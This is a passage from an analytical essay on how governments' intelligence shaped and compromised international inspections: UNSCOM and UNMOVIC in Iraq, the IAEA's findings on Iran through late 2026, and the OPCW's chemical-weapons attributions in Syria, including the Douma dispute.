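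This justifies making the recordings, but not letting one government keep material UNSCOM did not need. UNSCOM could have asked for its own analyst to attend the decoding, with the right to have that material destroyed. Washington would probably have refused. Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, said in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) that letting in the French, the Chinese and the Russians would have killed the operation.

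There is strong evidence that the United States obtained intelligence for its own use through UNSCOM, but much weaker evidence that it planned to from the start. Ritter hinted at a connection with a failed coup in June 1996. The CIA was backing plotters in the Special Republican Guard at the time, and nine of its covert operatives were on an UNSCOM team trying to inspect the Guard's sites. An Iraqi told Ritter that the plotters were using the inspectors. Ritter denied this at the time and later conceded that he had no direct evidence for it.

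### Antennas hidden in UNSCOM's cameras

UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons facilities, and someone had to drive out regularly to change the tapes and batteries. The United States offered to build radio relays so that inspectors in Baghdad could watch the pictures live. The Post reported on 2 March 1999 that the technicians who installed the relays in 1996 were covert operatives, and that they hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units.

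Springer pointed out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation, unlike the radio intercepts, ran without UNSCOM's knowledge and sought information unrelated to banned weapons. The American defence of the radio intercepts therefore does not apply to it. UNSCOM had asked for better pictures from its cameras and did not need to hear Iraqi officers talking to their infantry.

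The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker, however. The Post relied on documents and unnamed government employees. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, White House spokesman David Leavy said everything the United States had done was meant to support UNSCOM but would not say whether UNSCOM had known. Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied knowing of the operation, but they would have done so whether or not the story was true.

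Ekéus seems to have believed it. He told Frontline that the people who ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler was more guarded, telling Scoblic that there was a credible argument that someone had added an extra circuit to UNSCOM's equipment, but that he could not know what others had done behind his back.

Ritter partly supported the story. He said he had once noticed suspicious activity in Iraq under UNSCOM's name. He thought it was meant to benefit the United States, and he did not think Ekéus had approved it. He took his concerns to Duelfer. By Ritter's account, Duelfer told him to stop digging because he was getting into national security matters and could get in trouble with the FBI. Ritter gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum and did not pursue the matter further. He admitted that he might have misread what he saw, and he did not say that it involved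 the cameras.

Ritter also admitted that a true UNSCOM official might have gone to Ekéus. He said he had not done so because "I'm American, above all else". Ritter was one of the loudest critics of American interference in UNSCOM, yet he had put his country's secrets ahead of his duty to his UN superior. The Post's report is probably true, but the American government has not confirmed it.

### Whether UNSCOM's information helped to choose bombing targets

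On 16 December 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing inspections, the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes called Operation Desert Fox. Arkin studied the target list and interviewed almost a dozen officers and analysts familiar with the planning. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999), he divided the 100 targets as follows.

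| Type of target | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Palaces, secret police, guards and other supports of the regime | 49 |
| Air defences | 35 |
| Sites linked to chemical or biological weapons or to missiles | 13 |
| Republican Guard bases in the south | 3 |

American aircraft struck only two installations associated with protecting Saddam during the 1991 war, but such installations made up a fifth of the Desert Fox target list. Arkin wrote that planners based their targeting folders on folders UNSCOM had compiled when preparing to inspect particular buildings.

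As an example, Ritter described a military briefer's photograph he had seen of barracks in Tikrit, which his team had discovered. Bombs had hit the two places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and Ritter argued that only someone who had been inside could have known where those places were. Butler strongly doubted this because he did not think the Pentagon would rely on any one source for something as serious as targeting. That is a good reason to doubt that UNSCOM was the only source, but the planners could still have used its information alongside other sources.

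American officials partly conceded the point, telling TIME that the radio intercepts had recorded details about possible bombing targets, but they described the help as moderate. Ritter had quarrelled with his government, and Arkin was less independent than his article suggested if he had recently worked for Annan's office. The officials, however, made their admission while trying to defend the operation. Together, the three accounts make it likely that information gathered through UNSCOM reached the people choosing targets, though they don't establish how many targets would have been different without it.

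Some of that information came from ordinary inspections. Arkin reported that UNSCOM's cameras were monitoring the suspected missile factories and that its inspectors had listed equipment Iraq could not replace. Inspectors needed such a list to tell whether Iraq was rebuilding its missiles, but a bomber crew could also use it to destroy the most important equipment. This is the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it gave Iraq a reason to fear even inspections that stayed within UNSCOM's mandate.

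### How collecting too much made the accusation true

UNSCOM could have answered Iraq's accusations of spying more easily if it had collected only what it needed to find weapons. The radio intercepts made the accusations partly true, which Iraq could use to discredit all of UNSCOM's work, including its accounts of missiles and nerve agents.

If TIME's figure for the British analysts is right and 99% of the recordings were useless to UNSCOM, then 1,000 hours of tape held ten hours about hidden weapons and 990 about other things. Most of the rest was presumably trivial, but a government planning air strikes or a coup would want some of it, such as a conversation about where a guard unit was going to spend the night. Nobody can pick out the useful ten hours before decoding all 1,000, so whoever decodes the tapes gets everything. For the same reason, some designers of inspections for AI want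 to filter data before it leaves a site.

UNSCOM inspectors sometimes ran into Saddam's personal security by accident. In September 1997 Diane Seaman, an American biologist leading an inspection of a food laboratory, seized briefcases from two men of the Special Security Organization. The papers inside came from the organization's biological activities staff and mentioned a toxin that Iraq had once put into weapons. Ritter and Seaman set off that night with a convoy to inspect the organization's offices among the presidential buildings, and Iraqi guards nearly opened fire on them.

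Ritter later concluded, in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000), that the staff had tested Saddam's food and other things he came into contact with. From the guards' point of view, foreigners had taken papers about how they protected their president from poison and were now driving towards his palace at night. The inspectors had believed they were looking for germ weapons.

Iraq was lying to UNSCOM, and Ekéus said the intercepts had helped it counter the concealment, so collecting less would have hurt the inspections. But the benefit was smaller than inspectors had hoped, because they could not act in time on the warnings they overheard. They were also risking their access to the country, and one retired CIA officer told Vest and Madsen he hoped the information had been worth losing it.

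### UNMOVIC's reforms

Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and banned its monitoring in October, and the staff left Baghdad just before the December bombing, so the spying reports did not end the inspections. Ritter blamed the bombing for the final break, because the United States and Britain had justified it with an UNSCOM report that the Security Council had not yet discussed.

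But the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* noted that they might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility. According to RFE/RL, Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and France wanted an inspectorate that did not rely on officials lent by governments. According to Springer, a UN panel reported in March 1999 that inspections should continue and, if anything, be more intrusive. But it recommended using UN employees wherever possible, and using inspections only to carry out the Council's resolutions. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so it was hardly hostile to inspectors.

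In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Russia, France and China abstained, according to The Washington Institute. Annan nominated Ekéus to lead UNMOVIC, but Russia objected, partly because of his ties to UNSCOM, the Jamestown Foundation reported. The job went to Hans Blix, another Swede, who had headed the IAEA.

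UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, and the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government. Their salaries came from Iraq's oil sales, which the UN controlled. UNSCOM had also received some of that money, but UNMOVIC used it to hire its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Blix also made a rule that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get none in return.

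The one-way rule was the most useful of these reforms. It would have ruled out the 1998 arrangement, in which the NSA received everything and UNSCOM received extracts. But Blix still had to report his findings to the Security Council, where the governments with the largest intelligence services had seats. Any government that supplied a tip could also watch where the inspectors went next, and governments could choose which tips to supply.

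Some tips were good, but even those could be hard to interpret. UNMOVIC found a stash of documents after a tip from an intelligence agency. Blix told the Arms Control Association that the stash might have been part of a wider effort to hide papers in private homes, or that one scientist might simply have taken his work home.

The staffing reform was weaker because a UN contract changes who pays an inspector, but not where the inspector trained or which country the inspector puts first in a crisis. Ritter, for example, had thought of himself as an UNSCOM official but still protected an American secret.

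The reforms also failed to get inspectors back into Iraq. The Iraqi government dismissed UNMOVIC as a repackaged UNSCOM and refused to admit it for almost three years, giving way only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. In January 2003 Saddam accused the new inspectors of intelligence work as well, but nobody has published evidence that a government used UNMOVIC as the United States had used UNSCOM. This was a short test of the reforms, because UNMOVIC's inspectors, like the IAEA's, had less than four months before the war.

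UNMOVIC's rules could not protect the rest of the UN from spying. In 2004 Clare Short, a former member of Tony Blair's cabinet, said that British intelligence had spied on Annan before the war and that she had read the transcripts, as Scoop's *Spying On UN Sec. General Part Of Larger Campaign To Undermine UN* recounted. A UN spokesman said that such spying would be illegal if it had happened. The British government did not confirm her claim, but she had been in a position to see such documents. A one-way rule controls only what officials hand over, so it cannot stop a government from bugging their offices.

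## The IAEA's findings on Iran

The IAEA also needs intelligence from governments, because a state that hides nuclear work does not declare the sites. Foreign intelligence has guided the agency's inspectors in Iran for more than twenty years, and Iran says this intelligence has also corrupted the agency's conclusions. The dispute escalated in June 2025, when the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. By December 2026, inspectors had gone almost eighteen months without seeing Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

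### How a government's secrets reach the secretariat

The IAEA's Statute asks members to share any information they think would help it. In February 1993 the United States showed the Board satellite photographs of sites where North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. More often an intelligence service briefs a few officials in Vienna or gives them copies of documents, with conditions on their use.

The secretariat then looks for details it can check. If a document names a company, analysts can search trade records for its purchases. If it names a building, they can study satellite images and ask to take swabs there. Work with uranium leaves microscopic particles that are hard to clean away, so a swab can confirm a tip years later. The agency also asks the accused state for an explanation. The state sees the questions and perhaps some of the documents, but whoever supplied them decides whether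 the state may keep copies, and the agency doesn't have to identify the supplier.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) and the book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), both by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argue that a government often wants to expose a violation but fears revealing how it found out. A published satellite photograph, for example, shows rivals how sharp the camera is. A monitoring body that can keep secrets eases the problem because it can act on the photograph without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson found that governments gave the IAEA more intelligence after it improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The reforms may not be the only cause, since the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 gave governments another reason to share intelligence.

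Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives governments with many satellites and spies subtle influence, because they can choose which violations the agency hears about. Suppliers are willing to share intelligence because it is kept secret, but that secrecy also makes it harder for an innocent state to show that a document is false.

### The forged papers from Niger

In January 2003 President George W. Bush said that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. An Italian journalist had given the American embassy in Rome papers that appeared to record a sale of 500 tonnes from Niger to Iraq. The IAEA asked for the evidence in December 2002 and received copies on 4 February 2003, when the US government cautioned that it could not confirm the reports.

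Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team, found errors in the papers with an internet search. One letter from October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from Niger's president, cited a constitution that the country had already replaced. The agency compared the form, wording and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger. It also questioned Iraq, which described an official's 1999 visit to Niger that might have started the story. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic.

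This did not prevent the war. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong about Iraq, and the invasion began four days later. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the American government had been listening to ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats to find grounds to remove him.

The forgery did not disprove the claim that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. Britain maintained that it had other intelligence, and an official British inquiry in 2004 judged the claim well-founded. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

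The agency could expose this forgery because it had complete copies of the papers and could check their claims against public facts and genuine letters that the country concerned was willing to supply. It had neither advantage with the most important documents on Iran.

### The disputed documents behind the 2011 annex

In 2005 the United States gave the IAEA access to a large collection of electronic files, which American officials said came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The files appeared to describe work on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead that could carry a nuclear device. Iran called the files fabrications. In a 117-page reply to the agency in 2008, Iran confirmed some of the names and places in them but said the work had been conventional or had never happened.

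Iran had a fair procedural complaint, because the agency had shown Iranian officials some of the material but did not have permission to give them copies. ElBaradei publicly asked the suppliers to allow it. A scientist can check a forged report's dates against his diary and its format against his own files much more easily with a copy than after seeing a few slides in a meeting.

In November 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, published a long annex on the possible military side of Iran's programme. Its information came from the disputed files, material from more than ten governments, and the agency's own interviews, satellite images and procurement records. The secretariat judged this information credible overall, and some of it matched what the agency had learned from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Robert Kelley, a former senior IAEA inspector, objected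 that much of the evidence was old and that the agency had not shown the work was continuing.

The agency's final assessment, in December 2015, was narrower than many of Iran's critics had expected. The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003 and that some activities continued afterwards, but it found no credible signs of any after 2009. It also concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

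In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said a second warehouse, at Turquzabad, stored nuclear equipment. IAEA inspectors took swabs at Turquzabad in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. The archive was also consistent with the earlier files. The 2011 annex was therefore probably broadly right, though nobody has publicly authenticated every document it relied on. The swabs are better evidence than the files because inspectors collected them and Israel supplied only the location.

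### The report, the vote and the attack in June 2025

The IAEA investigated undeclared work in Iran from 2002 to 2015 and resumed after a pause, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Its Board passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 telling Iran to cooperate (IAEA, 2025). Iran responded to the last one by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Power reactors usually need less than 5%, and weapons need about 90%.

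The Board had also asked Rafael Grossi, the director-general, for a full assessment. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The secretariat concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. It assessed that all three sites had been part of a secret, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

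The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group critical of Iran's programme, highlighted the secretariat's evidence that Iran had cleaned up sites and given contradictory answers. The secretariat also described its questions about Lavisan-Shian and a fourth place, Marivan, as "no longer outstanding", but explained that this did not mean they were resolved, so Iran and its critics could each quote the part that suited them. The Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy*, read the IAEA's report as showing clear evidence that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations but no evidence of a current illicit programme.

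On 12 June the Board adopted a resolution from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Nineteen of its 35 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance, and that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". But neither the Board nor the secretariat said that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapon.

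Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that the agency's report had confirmed there was no evidence of non-compliance or diversion (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*). He was right about diversion but wrong about compliance, because failing to declare nuclear material is itself a breach. Iran announced that it would open another enrichment site.

Israel attacked the next day. On 17 June Grossi told CNN that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. This was consistent with his May report, but Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian Foreign Ministry's spokesman, accused him of obscuring this until it was too late. Every government on the Board could have read it in the report before voting. Still, if Grossi had said so as plainly in public before 12 June, it would have been harder to present the Board's finding as evidence of an imminent bomb.

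The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites, and the fighting ended two days later. The Board had no power to authorise force, and it had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Israel said it was acting on its own intelligence that Iran was moving towards a bomb. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) presents the finding as the start of an escalation that culminated in the air strikes. But Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first meant to attack in April. If so, the vote did not prompt the plan, though it may have affected the date or made the attack easier to justify.

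The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The secretariat replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

### Iran's charges of bias, leaks and collusion

Iran accuses Grossi of bias partly because of how he responded to the bombing. In November 2026 its mission in Vienna accused him of a double standard on attacks against nuclear facilities, according to *Iran's Vienna mission slams Grossi's 'selective outrage' over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026), a report by the Iranian state-owned Press TV. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the Israeli attack that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and had cited earlier decisions by the agency's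 members that such attacks violate the UN Charter. But he did not condemn the governments that carried out the attacks, one of which can veto his candidacy for UN Secretary-General. It is fair to criticize him for that, but it has no bearing on whether there was uranium at Turquzabad.

The charge of bias is stronger against the Board. According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Baghaei complained that the Board's September 2026 resolution demanded compliance without acknowledging the attacks. The Board's June 2026 resolution, which the IAEA published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), did the same. In it the Board regretted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's uranium for a year, but did not mention that two governments had bombed the sites. The secretariat's reports describe the attacks at length, so the omission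 came from the governments that drafted and passed the resolution.

Iran makes two complaints about leaks. The first is that the agency's reports reach Western journalists before publication. Baghaei called this a structural and intentional flaw, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The reports do leak. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), from the Associated Press, quoted a confidential report on 13 November 2026, the day member states received it. But any of those states could have supplied it, and an early leak lets one side shape the headlines without changing the findings.

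The second complaint is that Grossi gives secrets to Iran's enemies. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made this accusation in an interview with Russia Today, according to the Turkish agency Anadolu and Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Nobody has published evidence for it.

Two IAEA inspectors did make a mistake at Fordow, the underground enrichment plant that the United States later bombed. After an inspection on 14 May 2025, they took some pages describing the inside of the plant to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at Fordow. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and said it regretted the oversight. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report on the safeguards agreement, the pages contained nothing that compromised Fordow's security. Iran barred the two inspectors. The agency called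 this unjustified, saying nobody had breached confidentiality.

The agency's account is plausible. A spy could have memorised or photographed the papers, and would have had little reason to take ones that Iran would miss. Western governments had also been studying Fordow for more than fifteen years. But the pages were out of Iran for up to twelve days, and Iran has only the agency's word that no one else saw them. Because the United States used UNSCOM's equipment to spy on Iraq, an Iranian security officer could reasonably ask for more proof.

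The charge of collusion with Israel has some basis. Israel supplies the agency with intelligence, and after the May 2025 report Iran accused Israel of supplying false information, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World. The secretariat based that report on "all safeguards-relevant information available", according to the IAEA's introduction to it, and readers cannot tell which parts came from Israeli intelligence. In June 2025 Iranian media also published what they said were stolen Israeli documents showing that Grossi had worked closely with Israel. The documents came from Iran's intelligence service, which has an obvious interest in discrediting him, and nobody independent has authenticated them.

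The agency has its own swabs, satellite images and letters from Iran, so Iran's charge is weaker than it would be if the case rested only on Israeli documents. Iran has suggested that saboteurs could have planted uranium particles. An intelligence service could probably do that at one warehouse, but it would have had to do it at several sites, and planted particles would not account for Iran's contradictory explanations afterwards.

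### Claims about Palantir's software

Palantir is an American data-analysis company whose customers include US intelligence agencies and Israel's defence ministry. After the June 2025 attacks, commentators claimed that Palantir's AI had predicted an Iranian bomb and that the IAEA had turned the prediction into a finding. Some described a system called Mosaic as a Palantir product.

MOSAIC was the IAEA's programme to modernise its safeguards computer systems, which it completed in 2018. The new systems help staff handle states' declarations, plan inspections and combine information about a country. Palantir was involved in the programme. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the company's software was at the analytical core of the platform, where it mapped connections between people, places and nuclear material and helped the agency plan inspections. Analysts still manually check the news items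 that the agency's software ranks.

There is no public evidence that any of this software produced a conclusion about Iran's intentions, or that it passed Iranian data to Israel or the United States. Grossi also reported in May 2025 that he had no credible sign of a current weapons programme, which he would be unlikely to have done if the secretariat had adopted a software prediction that Iran would build a bomb. The findings against Iran concerned uranium particles and Iran's unsatisfactory answers, and inspectors had been asking about some of these issues since 2019.

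The software may still influence where analysts look. Suppose a foreign intelligence service reports that an engineer worked for a suspect company. On a chart of connections, the engineer's former employers, travel companions and suppliers would all appear more closely connected to that company, and one tip could look like several. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened, because the agency does not publish its data or its software settings.

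### Access since the attacks

The Western case is now more about inspectors' access than about the old sites. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location to the agency. The June 2025 attacks hit seven facilities that had contained nuclear material and an unfinished reactor, and Iran says they also hit a new enrichment plant. The other thirteen facilities were undamaged, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's report of 4 June 2026. During the period the report covers, inspectors entered only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

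The inspectors most want to see Iran's enriched uranium. The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. The total contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. By the agency's yardstick of 25 kg per weapon, that is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches the material further. The agency is supposed to check such material every month. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

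Iran's delay in declaring its new enrichment plant at Isfahan left another gap. Iran told the agency about the plant just before the attacks, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, a state must submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran stopped applying the rule in 2021 and denies that it is binding, while the agency says no state can drop it unilaterally. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the plant's design papers at an office in Tehran, which would not have required entering a bombed building. In November it still did not know exactly where the plant was.

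Najafi says that the attacks made safe access "materially impossible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). This is a good argument for bombed tunnels during a war, but a poor one for the undamaged research reactor in Tehran or for the written report on its nuclear material that Iran owes the agency. Inspectors also visited Bushehr in June 2026, even though Iran had reported several attacks on its grounds that spring, so Iran could evidently admit inspectors in wartime when it wanted to.

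Iran has a stronger reason for silence, because its enemies could use an honest answer to choose what to bomb. In November 2025 the Board instructed Grossi to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. The United States reads those reports, and it had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites five months earlier. This is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's theory. But a government moving uranium to a secret bomb factory would also refuse to say where the uranium was, and would give the same reason.

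In August 2025 Iran proposed that the agency request each visit to an undamaged site separately. For damaged sites, Iran would first submit a report and then negotiate over cooperation. The secretariat said it would adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns but would not replace the safeguards agreement. On 9 September Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi signed a compromise in Cairo that set out procedures for inspecting all declared sites and material. Two months later Iran had taken no steps to carry it out, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

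### From the Board to the Security Council

The Board passed three more resolutions on Iran between November 2025 and September 2026.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Board decided | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Israel attacked the next day |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Told Iran to comply fully and account for its uranium | Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day |
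| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the finding and demanded access | Iran allowed no inspections in the next reporting period |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Iran refused to discuss monitoring under threat of attack |

The war resumed between the second and third of these votes. Grossi advised on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and the agency again stopped its inspections. The two sides were still exchanging strikes in September.

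With the September resolution, the Board carried out a duty it had postponed since June 2025. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the resolution's four sponsors, argues that the Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance and that the Board had repeatedly given Iran more time. If so, the duty already applied in 2025. The Board had let diplomacy decide the timing of a legal step, which is politicization in the sense used here, although in this case it helped Iran.

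Russia, China and Niger voted against reporting Iran. After the June 2025 vote, Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, argued that a resolution with 19 votes lacked "wide and convincing support", according to Mehr News Agency's *Anti-Iran resolution at IAEA BoG not enjoy wide support* (2025). Baghaei made a similar argument in 2026, noting that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. Abstentions do not count under the Board's rules, so the objection is political rather than legal, and it has become weaker. The same governments voted in November 2025, June 2026 and early September 2026, because the Board's membership changes after the General Conference each September. Over those ten months, support rose by four votes and abstentions fell by four. The totals do not show whether governments changed their votes because of the missing uranium or pressure from Washington.

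Russia and China also reject the return of UN sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered a procedure under the 2015 nuclear deal, and they say that six Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force in September 2025 as a result. Russia and China say that the procedure was invalid and that the Council's role under the deal ended that October. They voted against adopting the agenda at a 2026 Council meeting on non-proliferation, according to the UN Security Council's record, *Non-proliferation*. Neither country is neutral, since both are allies of Iran and Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant. New sanctions are unlikely because both can veto them.

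The dispute over sanctions also affects the secretariat's work. The Board told Grossi to report on the revived resolutions, so his reports now cover obligations that two permanent members of the Security Council say do not exist. He is following his governing body's instructions, but Iran can now challenge part of each report on legal grounds without disputing any measurements.

On 19 November 2026 the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Najafi answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported. Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Donald Trump was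 threatening Iranian nuclear facilities. It also said it was committed to full safeguards once conditions allowed.

Iran also worried about the agency's confidentiality. The US government was offering up to $20 million, and possible relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and scientists, according to Al-Monitor's *US offers $20 mn reward for info on 'Iran's nuclear program'* (2026). Iran wrote to the agency about the offer and asked it to make sure that nobody disclosed or exploited the information it held. Every inspector who has worked at the sites has such information, as do Iranian engineers and guards.

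## Who used chemical weapons: the OPCW's attributions

After a gas attack in Syria's civil war, OPCW inspectors could prove that someone had released chlorine but still not know who. IAEA inspectors in Iran seldom have this problem, because they usually know whose uranium they are measuring. A government can accept a finding that chlorine was used and blame its enemies, but once inspectors name its own air force, it has to admit the attack or argue that the inspectors are wrong.

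### The veto of 2017 and the vote of 2018

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which began work in Syria in 2014, could say only whether someone had used a chemical as a weapon. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism to name those responsible. The Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for using mustard gas. On 26 October 2017 it also blamed the government for an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun that April.

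Russia had vetoed an extension of the mechanism two days before that report came out, and it vetoed two more in November. Its diplomats complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that others had collected. These were real weaknesses, though the investigators had also matched impurities in the sarin to Syria's own stockpile. Russia's rival draft would have extended the mechanism on condition that it redo the investigation, but only four Council members voted for it, and the mandate lapsed.

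Governments that wanted attribution then turned to the Conference of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. The mandate covered cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the joint mechanism had not reported. A new Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later.

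Russia maintains that the decision was *ultra vires*, or beyond the OPCW's legal powers. It argues that the Convention leaves it to the Security Council to assign blame, and that giving the OPCW this power requires an amendment, which any single member can block. Supporters reply that Article VIII lets the Conference review compliance and act to promote the treaty's purpose. They add that the verification annex requires inspectors to report anything that might identify the origin of a weapon, and that the team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding of non-compliance. These are good arguments for reporting where a weapon came from, but weaker ones for a standing team whose job is to name culprits. Russia's objection is less convincing because it had just closed down an investigation whose authority it accepted.

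In April 2020 the OPCW (2020) published its first attribution, which held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights. The OPCW's investigators have also blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015. This is only weak evidence against the charge that they serve Syria's enemies, because no government defends Islamic State.

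### Douma and the 2019 report

In April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, an area beside Damascus that the government had besieged for five years. Talks on its surrender broke down on 6 April. The next evening, during heavy bombardment, residents reported gas at two buildings. Forty-three people died in one of them, and the other was empty. The rebels agreed to surrender the following morning.

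The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April, a week before inspectors reached the first building. By doing so, they committed themselves to the claim that a chemical attack had taken place, which nobody had yet verified. Syria and Russia had already claimed that rebels and rescue workers staged it. When the inspectors arrived, Russian military police controlled security at the sites.

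The inspectors found a yellow gas cylinder lying over a hole in a roof terrace of the first building. They found another in the second building, on a bed in a room with a hole in its ceiling. In an interim report in July 2018, the Fact-Finding Mission ruled out nerve agents but reached no conclusion about chlorine. In its final report, on 1 March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It said the cylinders were a possible source.

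The mission blamed nobody because the 2018 vote had not changed its mandate, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) explained. But readers could work out who was implicated. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*, independent analysts thought details in the report were consistent with the use of aircraft, which no rebel group had.

### Ian Henderson, Brendan Whelan and the leaks

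Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector stationed at the organisation's command post in Damascus, had helped to measure the cylinders. In a 15-page engineering assessment, he concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The assessment appeared in May 2019 on the website of a group of academics who argued that rebels had staged the attack.

That October Brendan Whelan, a chemist and the main author of the mission's first draft report, told an invited panel in Brussels that the OPCW had manipulated evidence to reach a conclusion decided in advance. WikiLeaks then published a series of internal documents. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), which is hostile to both men, notes that Whelan had reportedly described his draft as pointing to "a non chemical-related event", but the draft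 listed this as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack.

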